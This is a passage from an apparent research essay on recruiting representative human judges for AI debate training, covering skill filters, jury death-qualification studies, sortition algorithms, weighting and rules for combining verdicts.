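| Graduates | 35% | 40% | 65% | 70% |
| Non-graduates | 65% | 70% | 15% | 30% |

In the population, support for A is 0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 70% = 59.5%. In the judge pool, it is 0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 70% = 49%. A majority of the judges therefore favors B, although the developer never asked anyone about either answer. Since debaters learn to always take the side of the judges' majority, the trained system would give everyone answer B, which about 60% of the population rejects.

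A filter changes the majority only if graduates end up as more than two-thirds of the pool, which requires them to pass at about 3.7 times the rate of non-graduates. A test that 50% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates passed would leave A with 56% support. But weaker filters can change the majority when combined. If a developer used an attention check and then a writing test, and graduates were twice as likely to pass each one, they would be four times as likely to pass both, and A's support would fall to 49.5%.

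The change might also be an improvement. Graduates may favour B because they know a relevant fact. A good debate would then reveal that fact, and many non-graduates would switch to B too. The filter does harm if the two groups would still disagree after hearing the same arguments.

### Who fails an attention check?

The mildest filter in common use is the attention check, or screener, a survey question that looks ordinary but contains an instruction, such as to ignore the question and tick two particular boxes. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015), in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, recommend screeners for finding people who don't read online surveys properly. But their earlier paper, *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014), found that passing a screener is correlated with politically relevant characteristics. A study that drops everyone who fails therefore describes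 a narrower population than the one it recruited. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances advise using several screeners and reporting results at different levels of attention.

A developer could do the same with verdicts. People who answer at random pull any split towards 50–50, but they can't move the majority to the other side. Removing them should therefore widen the majority's lead. If the lead shrinks or reverses as the attention standard gets stricter, the filter is probably removing people who hold a particular view as well as people who weren't reading.

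The quality checks in DICES removed far more men than women, cutting men's share of the raters from 50% to 45%. One ground for removal was giving every conversation the same label. A careless rater might do that, but so might a careful one who thinks chatbots should be free to say anything.

### AI experts and the American public

Recruiting experts can change a panel's attitudes much more. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared two 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center. One covered 5,410 adults, weighted to represent the American population. The other covered 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them.

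| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

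A panel of these experts would probably start out much more favourable than the public to an answer that recommended using AI in schools. The two groups might hardly differ on whether a company should let people opt out of an AI system. Majorities of both also worried more about too little regulation than too much. So a developer can't check a filter on one subject and assume it is harmless on the rest.

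Balancing the experts by gender would only slightly narrow the gap with the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. A panel with equal numbers of each would be about 50% positive, which is six points closer to the public's 17% but still 33 points away. A developer would also get a panel that trusts companies more by recruiting experts from industry rather than universities. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

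We can't tell from the survey why experts are more positive. They may know more, they may expect to gain more, or people who like AI may be more likely to go into the field. Knowledge could explain some of the differences in predictions, such as 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expecting fewer jobs for truck drivers. Knowledge seems less likely to explain the whole difference in excitement. The expert figures also describe only the experts who replied, because there is no census of AI experts to weight the answers by.

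### Agreeing with the majority

A developer without an answer key might score judges by how often they agree with other judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists this as a possible filter, and Khan and colleagues used it as one criterion for choosing judges for debates about stories. It was reasonable there because each question had a right answer that careful readers tended to find, but it is riskier on questions of value.

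Suppose that a trial consists of 20 debates, ten about facts and ten about values. Careful judges get nine of the ten facts right, and the majority gets them all right. On the values, 70% of judges take one side every time and 30% take the other. These invented numbers give the following average scores for agreement with the majority:

| Judge | Facts | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with the majority's values | 9 | 10 | 19 |
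| Careful, with the minority's values | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Picks at random | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The person who picks at random outscores the careful dissenter, so any pass mark that removes the random picker will usually remove the dissenter too. Real minorities don't dissent on everything, which would make the effect smaller, but they would still lose marks for each sincere disagreement. This effect is also hard to notice, because once the dissenters have gone, the remaining judges agree nearly all the time, and the developer may take this as a sign of quality.

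The developer could find careless judges better by counting agreement only on debates with known answers, or by showing a judge the same debate twice, some weeks apart, with the order of the debaters reversed. A judge who picks at random will repeat her verdict about half the time, while a careful judge will usually repeat it whatever her values are. The repeat test would miss a judge who consistently picks the longer argument, so it works best alongside the debates with known answers.

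### Death qualification

American courts have long used a filter that is meant, like a skill test, to pick people who can do the job, but it selects them by their moral views. In a death-penalty case, the same jury traditionally decides first whether the defendant is guilty and then whether he should die. In a process lawyers call death qualification, courts exclude people who say they could never vote for death, because they couldn't do the second part of the job. This also excludes them from deciding guilt.

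Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984), in *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict*, tested whether death qualification changes verdicts about guilt. They recruited 288 Californian adults eligible for jury service, mostly through newspaper advertisements. By the legal test of the time, 258 could serve in a capital case and 30 could not. The researchers had already turned away anyone who admitted they couldn't decide guilt fairly. Everyone then watched a two-and-a-half-hour reconstruction of a real murder trial, in which the defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar and claimed self-defence.

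The people who could serve were significantly more likely to vote guilty, both straight after the video and after an hour of discussion in juries of 12. Most earlier studies had found a difference in the same direction. In one that Cowan and colleagues review, 44.7% of those who could serve voted to convict in a robbery-murder case, compared with 33.3% of those who couldn't. In another, Hans Zeisel collected 464 first votes from people who had sat on real juries in Chicago and New York. He grouped the votes by how the jury had split, to allow for the strength of the evidence. In ten of the 11 groups, jurors without scruples about the death penalty voted guilty more often than jurors with them.

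The effect on the average vote may still be small. If one person in ten is excluded and those people convict ten percentage points less often, removing them raises the average by only one point. The effect on a jury can be much larger. A jury of 12 drawn from the full population would have about a 72% chance of including at least one person from the excluded group, while a death-qualified jury would include none. If the verdict must be unanimous, the absence of one dissenter could change the result.

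Excluding these people may also have made the juries less careful. Cowan and colleagues compared nine juries made up entirely of people who could serve with ten that included two to four people who couldn't. After accounting for members' own attitudes to the death penalty, they found that members of the mixed juries were generally more critical of the witnesses, less satisfied with their jury and better at remembering the evidence. The comparison rests on only 19 juries, after the researchers dropped one because an amateur actor had dominated the discussion with arguments from the play *Twelve Angry Men*. But Cowan and colleagues plausibly suggest that the excluded jurors help by being different enough to challenge the others, even if they are no wiser. If debate panels discuss cases before voting, a filter that makes each judge more skilled could still make the panel as a whole less skilled.

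The filter also changed the panel's demographics. Cowan and colleagues note that it excludes more women, Black people and poor people. Capital Punishment in Context's *Death Qualification* cites research in which the filter excluded about 15% of White people and 25% of Black people. It also describes researcher Craig Haney's argument that the questions themselves can bias the jurors who remain. Asking about punishment before the trial suggests that they will have to decide a sentence, and so that the defendant is probably guilty. A developer who screened judges by asking whether they trusted vaccines might similarly signal to them which verdicts she expected.

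### The Supreme Court's reply

The U.S. Supreme Court considered these studies in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). Ardia McCree, a prisoner in Arkansas, argued that his trial was unfair because the state had removed opponents of the death penalty before his jury decided on guilt. The Court ruled against him, six to three.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the practice was constitutional even if the studies were right that it made juries somewhat more likely to convict. The Constitution requires courts to draw jurors from a fair cross-section of the community, but the Court said this applies to the pool, not to the jury that finally sits. The rule protects "distinctive" groups, such as Black people, women and Mexican Americans, from exclusion for reasons unrelated to their ability to serve. People who share only an attitude that would stop them doing part of a juror's job don't count as such a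 group. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the majority also thought the state could legitimately want jurors able to apply the law impartially at both stages of the trial.

The last point is reasonable, and a developer can fairly exclude someone who won't do what the job requires. But the rest of the ruling is about what the Constitution forbids. A judge pool could satisfy it without reflecting the public's values, because the ruling gives the least protection to shared attitudes, which are what value representativeness is about.

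The exclusion was also wider than it needed to be. The 30 people in the Californian study had all said they could decide guilt fairly. A court could let such people decide guilt and use another jury for the sentence, at some extra cost. A developer could even more easily excuse a judge from a particular kind of debate and keep her in the pool for the others.

### Can anyone tell which judges are biased?

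Lawyers in American trials also question possible jurors and try to remove those who seem likely to side against their client. Some clients pay consultants to help. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, tested how well such consultants predict jurors' verdicts. People recruited online filled in a questionnaire about their background and attitudes, read a summary of a case about an employee's dismissal, and gave a verdict. Three consultants saw the questionnaires and the case but not the verdicts, and predicted which side each person would favour.

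In a test group of 137 people, the consultants' majority prediction was right 69.3% of the time, compared with about 57% for always guessing that the person would side with the employee. A machine-learning model trained on 273 other people was right 81.8% of the time, and adding race and gender didn't improve it. The most useful answers were about workplace fairness, discrimination and responsibility, which fits the earlier evidence that attitudes predict a judge's decisions better than demographics do. The experiment covered a single case, used a questionnaire suited to it, and left out people who sided with neither party, so predictions about judges in debates on many subjects would probably be worse.

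Predicting how someone will vote also doesn't show that she is biased. If a developer used the model to remove everyone it predicted would favour the employee, then, going by the paper's figures, the employee's supporters would fall from 57% of the group to about 20%. With the consultants' less accurate predictions, they would fall to about 35%. More accurate predictions therefore remove one side's values more completely. In court, lawyers for both sides remove jurors, so their choices partly cancel out, but a developer choosing judges has no opponent to do the same. *Batson v. Kentucky*, a 1986 Supreme Court decision, bars lawyers from removing jurors because of their race, but Murthy and colleagues warn that a model's predictions can reflect race indirectly through other answers.

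It is reasonable to exclude someone who owns shares in a company from judging a debate about whether to ban its product, or to exclude someone who votes for whichever debater speaks first. Excluding people for their beliefs is harder to justify. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate raised the sceptics' accuracy by about as much as the mainstream judges', so excluding sceptics for bias would have removed people who could respond to evidence. It would be better to test for that ability directly, with debates on facts that go against a judge's beliefs.

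Even a test of open-mindedness can select for values. A pacifist may reject every argument for a war, however good, because she thinks killing is always wrong. Her refusal comes from her values, not a mistake about the evidence, and if 5% of the population are pacifists, a representative panel should include some. Excluding her for refusing to change her mind would select for values in the same way that death qualification does when it excludes jurors who oppose executions.

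### Filtering within groups

One remedy is to apply the skill filter separately in each group. In the invented example, the original test admitted 32.5% of the population, so the developer could admit the top 32.5% of graduates and the top 32.5% of non-graduates. Graduates would then make up 35% of the pool, and support for A would return to 59.5%. But this lowers the standard for non-graduates. Only 15% of them passed the original test, so more than half of those admitted would be people who had failed it.

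She could keep the standard and use fewer of the graduates who passed. For every 100 people tested, 32.5 pass, but only 15 can serve if the pool is to match the population on education. To find 1,000 judges, she would have to test about 6,700 people instead of 3,100. She could also keep everyone who passed and give the non-graduates' verdicts more weight, though that also has drawbacks.

Like quotas, these corrections work only if the people who pass share the values of the rest of their group. Suppose only 55% of the non-graduates who pass favour A, compared with 70% of all non-graduates. Even with the right share of graduates, only 49.75% of the pool would then favour A, so the majority would still have changed. The developer can check for this by asking everyone a few questions about values before the test, then comparing those who pass with those who fail in each group. The questions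 add little expense because she has to recruit and test everyone anyway.

### Training instead of excluding

Another remedy is to take a representative group and make its members better judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests methods such as practice, peer review, tournaments and lessons in mapping out arguments. If these work well enough, nobody has to leave the panel for lack of skill.

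People may still choose to drop out because training takes time, and those with long working hours or small children may leave first. If 90% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates in the invented example finished the course, graduates would make up about 45% of the pool and A's support would be about 57%. This error is much smaller than the one the test caused, and paying people properly for their time might reduce it further.

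The content of the training matters more. Judges can learn to notice a misleading quotation from feedback on factual debates, but feedback on the teacher's dilemma would teach them the trainer's opinion about mercy. Developers should therefore give feedback on verdicts only when the answer is known. On questions of value, they should comment only on how a judge reached her verdict, such as whether she overlooked an argument. Even that could favour people who like explicit reasoning, so it would be worth asking the judges about their values again after the training. Training seems a better starting point than exclusion, but no debate experiment has yet shown how much it can improve a weak judge.

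### Experts for facts, a representative panel for values

The most ambitious remedy is to have experts settle the factual disputes in a debate and a representative panel then decide what to do, taking the experts' findings as given. Neither group would need the other's qualifications. In the teacher's dilemma, someone who knows the school's rules could establish whether the student may resit the exam, and the panel could decide whether the teacher should overlook the cheating.

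Leaving factual questions to experts and value questions to the panel works if the factual question is narrow and has a clear answer. It is harder when a word such as "safe" involves both a fact and a value judgment. Experts might estimate that a medicine will cause a serious reaction in one user in 10,000, but whether a chatbot should call it safe depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. If the developer asks the experts whether the medicine is safe, they will decide both questions, and the panel won't know that a value judgment was made.

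Juries have a similar difficulty. Thompson, Cowan and colleagues (1984), in *Death Penalty Attitudes and Convicted Proneness*, identify two ways in which attitudes to the death penalty may affect a verdict. Jurors may interpret the same evidence differently, or they may need different amounts of certainty to convict. Two jurors could agree that a defendant is 85% likely to be guilty, but only one would convict because the other requires 95%. Insanity is another example, even though it sounds like a medical question. Ellsworth, Bukaty and colleagues (1984), in *Death-Qualified Jury and the Defense of Insanity*, concluded from a study of 35 adults that death qualification undermines the insanity defence.

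A developer can partly address this by asking experts for probabilities and leaving the panel to decide how much certainty is enough. That doesn't help when people's backgrounds affect how they read the evidence. Cowan and colleagues cite a study of mock jurors who saw a murder trial in which the defendant had been carrying a knife. Middle-class jurors were more likely to infer that he had planned the killing, while jurors from poorer backgrounds didn't find the knife unusual. Whether he planned it is a question of fact, and the jurors who knew more about carrying knives may have judged it better. If the experts all come from similar backgrounds, they could make the same mistake without noticing.

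People's values also affect which facts they look for. A judge who cares about mercy wants to know how hard the student's year has been, and one who cares about fairness wants to know whether the exam is graded on a curve, so that cheating lowers other students' marks. Experts who investigated only the first question would give the panel accurate information that favoured one side. Letting the panel choose the factual questions and ask the experts for more information would reduce this problem. The debaters can help too, because each has a reason to raise the facts that the other leaves out.

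## How can a representative panel be drawn?

A developer who has chosen a target population can recruit judges by taking whoever volunteers, setting quotas, drawing names at random from each part of the population, or combining a lottery with quotas, as citizens' assemblies do. Each method gives her more control than the one before it over who gets the chance to judge, but people can still decline under any of them.

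### Open recruitment

The easiest method is to advertise the task and accept whoever responds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) did this for a study in which people guessed which of two documents a human had written. The researcher advertised on Reddit, posted on LinkedIn and Instagram, and messaged about 300 contacts on WhatsApp. The Reddit advertisements appeared 32,000 times and brought 324 clicks on the survey, or about 1%. Across all channels, 251 people judged at least one pair of documents. Every channel used the same link, so the researcher couldn't tell which channel each judge came from, and it is unknown what population the judges represent.

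Crowd-work sites such as Prolific are more orderly because each worker has a profile and an approval rate, which is the share of their past work that researchers accepted. But workers still select themselves twice, first by joining the site and then by picking the study. Open recruitment therefore supplies judges quickly and cheaply but doesn't guarantee that they resemble the population they are meant to represent.

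Most debate experiments have used some version of it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had people judge debates about detective stories. They recruited judges through Prolific and paid them $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for naming the right culprit. They dropped 31 of the 400 submissions because the judge had failed questions about the story or read faster than 400 words a minute. The table compares their recruitment with that of four other experiments.

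| Experiment | Source of judges | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | New York University | Mostly student debaters and members of the research team |
| Khan and colleagues | Pareto | Annotators who did well in training and tests |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Prolific | Equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19 |
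| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Prolific | First language English, approval rate of 95%, about half with a false belief about the topic |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Prolific | Fluent in English, approval rate of 100% |

None of these experiments appears to have drawn its judges to match a population. That was reasonable, because the researchers wanted to know whether debate helps people reach a known answer, but it limits what their averages mean. If half the judges in a pool start with a false belief, the average describes an equally divided public, and the real public may be divided very differently. The approval-rate requirements also filter judges mildly for skill, which carries the same risks as any skill filter.

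### Quotas

With quotas, the developer decides how many judges she wants from each group and recruits until every group is full. If 35% of the population are graduates, a panel of 100 would have 35 graduates. This guarantees that the panel matches the population on the traits she chose, even if the applicants do not.

Quotas don't control who comes forward within each group, as the earlier example of technology enthusiasts showed. The national samples for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* still included only people who agreed to take a survey about chatbots through YouGov.

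Quotas on single traits can also miss combinations of traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that the right number of women and the right number of young people don't guarantee the right number of young women. A panel of 12 could meet quotas of six women and three people under 30 without including any women under 30. Setting a quota for every combination soon becomes impractical, because the combinations outnumber the seats. Two genders, four age groups, two levels of education and four regions make 64 combinations. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that the number of quotas can grow exponentially with the number of traits, until no panel can meet them all. A developer can instead set quotas for the few combinations she has reason to think matter, such as gender together with ethnicity in judgements of safety.

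### Stratified random sampling

Stratified random sampling starts from a list of the population rather than from applicants. The developer divides the list into groups, called strata, based on chosen traits and draws names at random within each group. Everyone on the list has a known chance of being invited, so enthusiasts have no advantage at this stage. If everyone accepted, the sample would have the right shares on the chosen traits and, apart from chance, would also resemble the population on traits nobody had thought to measure.

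It can be hard to get a list of people to draw from. In Germany, local authorities keep the population registers, so the organisers of a national assembly have to choose municipalities before they can choose people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies how to divide the invitation letters among municipalities, using data from the German assembly on nutrition. One of its rules is that a larger municipality should get at least as many letters as a smaller one if both are contacted. French organisers have dialled random telephone numbers instead. A company that wanted judges from 19 countries would have to solve this problem separately in each country.

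Even with a perfect list of the population, random invitations can produce an unrepresentative panel, because the people who accept may differ from those who decline. Suppose 60% of a population favours answer A to a value question and the rest favour B, and a developer invites 10,000 people chosen at random. If 3% of A's supporters accept and 5% of B's supporters do, she gets 180 judges who favour A and 200 who favour B, so most of her judges hold the minority view. Stratifying by age or education would correct this only if those traits explained why B's supporters were more willing to take part. Courts reduce the problem by making jury service compulsory, which a developer can't do.

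### How citizens' assemblies choose their members

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who meet to discuss a policy question and recommend an answer. Its organisers usually choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. The organisers invite thousands of people at random, and typically between 2% and 5% respond. An algorithm then draws the panel from these volunteers, subject to quotas such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. The volunteers tend to include too many graduates, and the quotas correct for that.

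Many panels may satisfy the quotas, so the algorithm also has to set the probability of choosing each one. Older algorithms added one person at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel, but they gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen, typically those with several over-represented traits. Flanigan and colleagues wanted to meet the quotas while keeping the volunteers' chances as equal as possible.

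A small invented case shows how their algorithm, LEXIMIN, does this. Six people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and also one younger and one older person. Ana and Ben are young graduates. Carl and Dora are older non-graduates. Eva is an older graduate, and Finn is a young non-graduate. Either Ana or Ben can sit with either Carl or Dora, but Eva can sit only with Finn, so there are five valid panels. In simplified form, the algorithm takes these steps:

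1. It starts with a valid panel, such as Ana and Carl.
2. It works out the fairest lottery over the panels found so far. The fairest lottery makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
3. It searches for the valid panel that would most improve the lottery and adds it. Here it would add Eva and Finn, and Ben and Dora.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no other panel would make the lottery fairer.
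5. It draws one panel from the final lottery.

The result is a lottery over three panels, each with a one-in-three chance of being chosen, so all six people have the same chance of a seat. The algorithm doesn't need to list every valid panel, which would be impossible for a real assembly, because there is always a fairest lottery that uses relatively few panels.

In practice, volunteers can't all have the same chance of being selected. If non-graduates are 30% of the volunteers but must fill 65% of the seats, they need, on average, more than four times a graduate's chance. LEXIMIN limits the inequality to what the quotas require. Flanigan and colleagues compared it with an older algorithm on ten real assemblies. In one, 321 people volunteered for 30 seats, so the average chance was 9.3%. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone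 at least 4.7%. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

This fairness applies only among volunteers. People who threw away the letter have no chance of a seat, and their absence may matter more to a developer than small inequalities among those who replied. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, an earlier paper by members of the same team, tried to equalise chances across the whole population by accounting for how likely different people are to volunteer. Flanigan and colleagues later acknowledged that the paper's assumptions don't fit current practice. No algorithm can include the views of people who would never accept an invitation.

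### What later algorithms improved

Because LEXIMIN draws from a short list of panels, it can force some people together and keep others apart. In the six-person case, Ana always sits with Carl and never with Dora, although the quotas don't require it. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose giving every valid panel the same chance. Drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas would do this, but it would take far too long. Their algorithm, MAXENTROPY, achieves the same result faster. It successfully drew a panel in 78 of 86 real assembly lotteries.

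Choosing panels more randomly can make individual chances less equal. With five equally likely panels, Eva and Finn would each serve 20% of the time and the other four people 40%. In a comparison of 47 real lotteries, the least likely volunteer's chance of selection averaged 3.4% under MAXENTROPY and 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A second algorithm, FAIRMAXENTROPY, aims to give each person the same chance as LEXIMIN does while spreading the selection over as many panels as possible. In the six-person case, Eva and Finn's panel would keep its one-in-three chance, and the other four panels would each have a one-in-six chance.

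Nobody can set a quota for everything that might affect a verdict, so the most relevant test for a developer concerns traits without quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one trait at a time, such as age, and checked how often the resulting panels still met them. For many traits, no panel on LEXIMIN's short list did. The more random lotteries did better, but they still draw from the same volunteers.

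Volunteers can also lie about themselves. Someone who falsely claims a rare trait can greatly improve her chance of a seat, and under LEXIMIN that chance can approach certainty in a large pool. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances without regard for the highest. An algorithm that only holds down the highest chances often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. The paper's algorithm, GOLDILOCKS, controls both the highest and lowest chances. Lying is probably a greater danger among debate judges than among assembly members if judging provides regular paid work. A developer could reduce the temptation by recording volunteers' traits before revealing which ones the panel needs.

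A further improvement lets outsiders check the draw. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) studied how to turn a fair selection into a simple lottery in which every listed panel has the same chance. Organisers in Michigan had already used such a lottery. They numbered 1,000 panels from 000 to 999 and drew three digits from lottery machines in a live event. Each volunteer could see how many panels she was on. An AI company has an interest in what its judges decide, so a public draw would help show that it hadn't picked the friendliest volunteers, though it wouldn't show how the company had found them.

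### How many judges does a panel need?

If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random panel of n people has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including nobody from it. For a group that is 10% of the population, the chance is 0.9¹², or about 28%, with a panel of 12, and just below 1% with a panel of 44. Getting the chance below 1% takes 90 members for a group that is 5% of the population and 459 for a group that is 1%.

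Quotas can guarantee a group a seat on a much smaller panel. But one seat out of 12 is 8.3% of the panel whether the group makes up 5% or 10% of the population, and there aren't enough seats for every group that might want one.

Including someone from each group is also easier than measuring how the public divides on a question. If the public is evenly split between two answers, the share of a random panel of 12 that favours either answer will usually fall within 28 percentage points of the true figure. The margin is about 15 points for a panel of 44, 10 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. A panel of 12 can therefore easily favour the minority answer on a question that splits the public 60/40.

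Small panels do less harm if the developer draws a new one for each debate. A group that is 10% of the population would be missing from 28% of 12-person panels, but over thousands of debates it would supply about 10% of the verdicts. If a single panel judged every debate, a group with no members on it would never have a say. A large representative pool with changing panels is therefore safer than a small permanent panel, even though permanent members would gain more experience.

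### Weighting an unbalanced pool

When a pool doesn't match the population, a developer can count some verdicts more than others. Suppose she has 1,000 judges, of whom 70% are graduates, perhaps because of a reading test, and the population is 35% graduates. She divides each group's share of the population by its share of the pool:

- graduates: 0.35 ÷ 0.70 = 0.5
- non-graduates: 0.65 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 2.17

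Each graduate's verdict then counts as half a verdict and each non-graduate's as a little over two. The 700 graduates have a total weight of 350 and the 300 non-graduates 650, in the same proportions as in the population.

The cost is precision, because a large part of the result now depends on only 300 people. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted judges that would give the same precision:

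(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ (700 × 0.5² + 300 × 2.17²) ≈ 632.

(The 632 uses the unrounded weight.) The margin of error on an evenly split question grows modestly, from 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points. If the developer instead dismissed graduates until the pool matched the population, she would have only about 460 judges left.

Weighting reduces precision sharply when a group is very scarce among the judges. If a group makes up 10% of the population but supplies only ten of the 1,000 judges, each of the ten needs a weight of 10, which is 11 times everyone else's. The effective sample size falls to 550. More seriously, those ten people represent a tenth of the population, so two or three unusual recruits among them could noticeably change the result. Weighting cannot correct for a group that has no judges at all.

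In debate training, the developer could get the same balance by giving non-graduates 65% of the debates. Each non-graduate would then judge more than four times as many debates as each graduate. That avoids unequal weights, but the system would still depend heavily on 300 people, who would also have more time to tire or change their views.

Like quotas, weighting removes the imbalance only if the judges in each group resemble the people in that group who were left out. If the non-graduates who passed a reading test have different values from those who failed it, the weighted result can still be wrong. The weighted panel would match the census either way, so comparing it with the census can't reveal the problem.

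### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a study by researchers at Prolific, is the largest recent attempt to apply quotas and weighting to judgements of AI. The researchers recruited 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a subject, talked to two anonymous models at once, and said which was better, but the study included no debates.

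The HUMAINE project recruited people for 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, and aimed for similar numbers in each. Similar numbers provide enough data on small groups, such as supporters of the British Green Party, but don't match either country's population. To correct for this, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each group's opinion of an AI model differed from the average, then averaged these differences, weighting each group by its share of the population. If people over 55 liked an AI model less than others did, its score fell in proportion to their share of the population.

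Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A developer who had recruited mostly young people would have overrated the model.

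HUMAINE shows that this kind of recruitment is practical on a large scale, but it doesn't fully represent the two countries. Its groups leave out gender and education, both of which Petrova and colleagues list as possible additions. Its model adds up the separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it could miss effects that appear only in combination, like those Homan and colleagues found in safety ratings. The paper describes its population weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party support, so the political weights must have another source. Everyone in the study had also joined Prolific, and people over 55 who do paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age. Weighting by age can't correct for that difference.

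### Pay, language and time

Pay affects who agrees to judge. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour and Liu and colleagues paid $18. Either rate may attract a student between lectures, while a nurse with two children may need much more, or childcare. One hourly rate across several countries would also attract different parts of society in each country. A developer who wants busy people on the panel should expect to pay them more than the minimum that fills the places, and to let them judge at hours that suit them. The bonus that Liu and colleagues paid for correct answers makes sense only where there is a correct answer. On value questions, a bonus for agreeing with other judges would encourage people to hide their views.

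Language requirements exclude people before any quota applies. Carro and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English, which rules out many immigrants even in English-speaking countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used professional translators to translate its requests and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Debates are longer, and they are harder to translate because a small change in tone could make one side more persuasive. The AI debaters could instead argue in each judge's own language, but then judges in different countries would hear different debates. If the judges reached different verdicts, the developer couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the question or some had heard better arguments.

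Judges also drop out. If a fifth of the remaining judges left after each of three sessions, a panel of 44 would shrink to about 22. Even if they left at random, the chance of having nobody from a group that is 10% of the population would rise from 1% to about 10%. Departures probably aren't random, since those with the least free time are likely to go first. The developer can keep reserves with the same traits as the people most likely to leave. She should also compare the views of those who left with the views of those who stayed, because a reserve who matches on age and region may not match on anything else.

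Long debates make representative panels expensive. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* took about 11 minutes per session. At $18 an hour, each verdict costs $3.30, and a 44-person panel costs about $145 per debate. A million debates would cost $3.3 million with one judge each and $145 million with 44, before recruitment. At the usual response rates for citizens' assemblies, recruiting a pool of 1,000 volunteers takes between 20,000 and 50,000 invitations.

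A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between many debates with one judge each and fewer debates with a panel. Single judges drawn at random from a representative pool give the right mix of verdicts across training, which may be enough for questions of fact. But one verdict per debate shows very little about how the public divides on that question. For questions of value, it seems better to pay for large panels on a few hundred carefully chosen debates than for single judges on many thousands.

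## How should the verdicts of several judges be combined?

A panel of 11 judges gives 11 verdicts on a debate, but the debaters need a single result to learn from, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts. For questions of fact, she can look for the rule that is most often right, but there is no such test for questions of value, and every rule gives some judges more influence than others.

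### Condorcet's jury theorem

In the 1780s the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every judge has the same chance p of being right, and the judges err independently, so one judge's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. If p is above 50%, the majority of a panel is right more often than a single judge. Adding judges brings the majority's accuracy towards 100% in that case, but towards zero if p is below 50%.

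Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For 11 judges, one adds up the chances that six or more are right:

Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 11. The table gives the majority's accuracy for panels of different sizes.

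| Judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

The last column matters for representative panels because most of the public is wrong about some questions. A large panel that matched the public would get those questions wrong nearly every time. Voting can help on them only if the debate raises the typical judge's accuracy above 50%.

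A simple majority also ignores differences in skill. If the developer knew each judge's accuracy, p, the best rule for independent judges would be to weight each vote by log(p / (1 − p)). *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five people, three of whom are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. Their weights are about 0.41 for each of the first three, 0.85 for the fourth and 2.2 for the fifth. The best judge outweighs the other four together, so the panel always follows her verdict and is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority.

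The developer won't know each judge's exact accuracy, but a rough idea may be enough. Abramowitz and colleagues imagine a chair who weights the five judges by how often each would agree with her own judgement. A chair who is right only 60% of the time gives the best judge much too little weight, yet the panel is still right 89.8% of the time. On a question of value, however, the same chair would give the most weight to people who share her values.

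### When judges make the same mistakes

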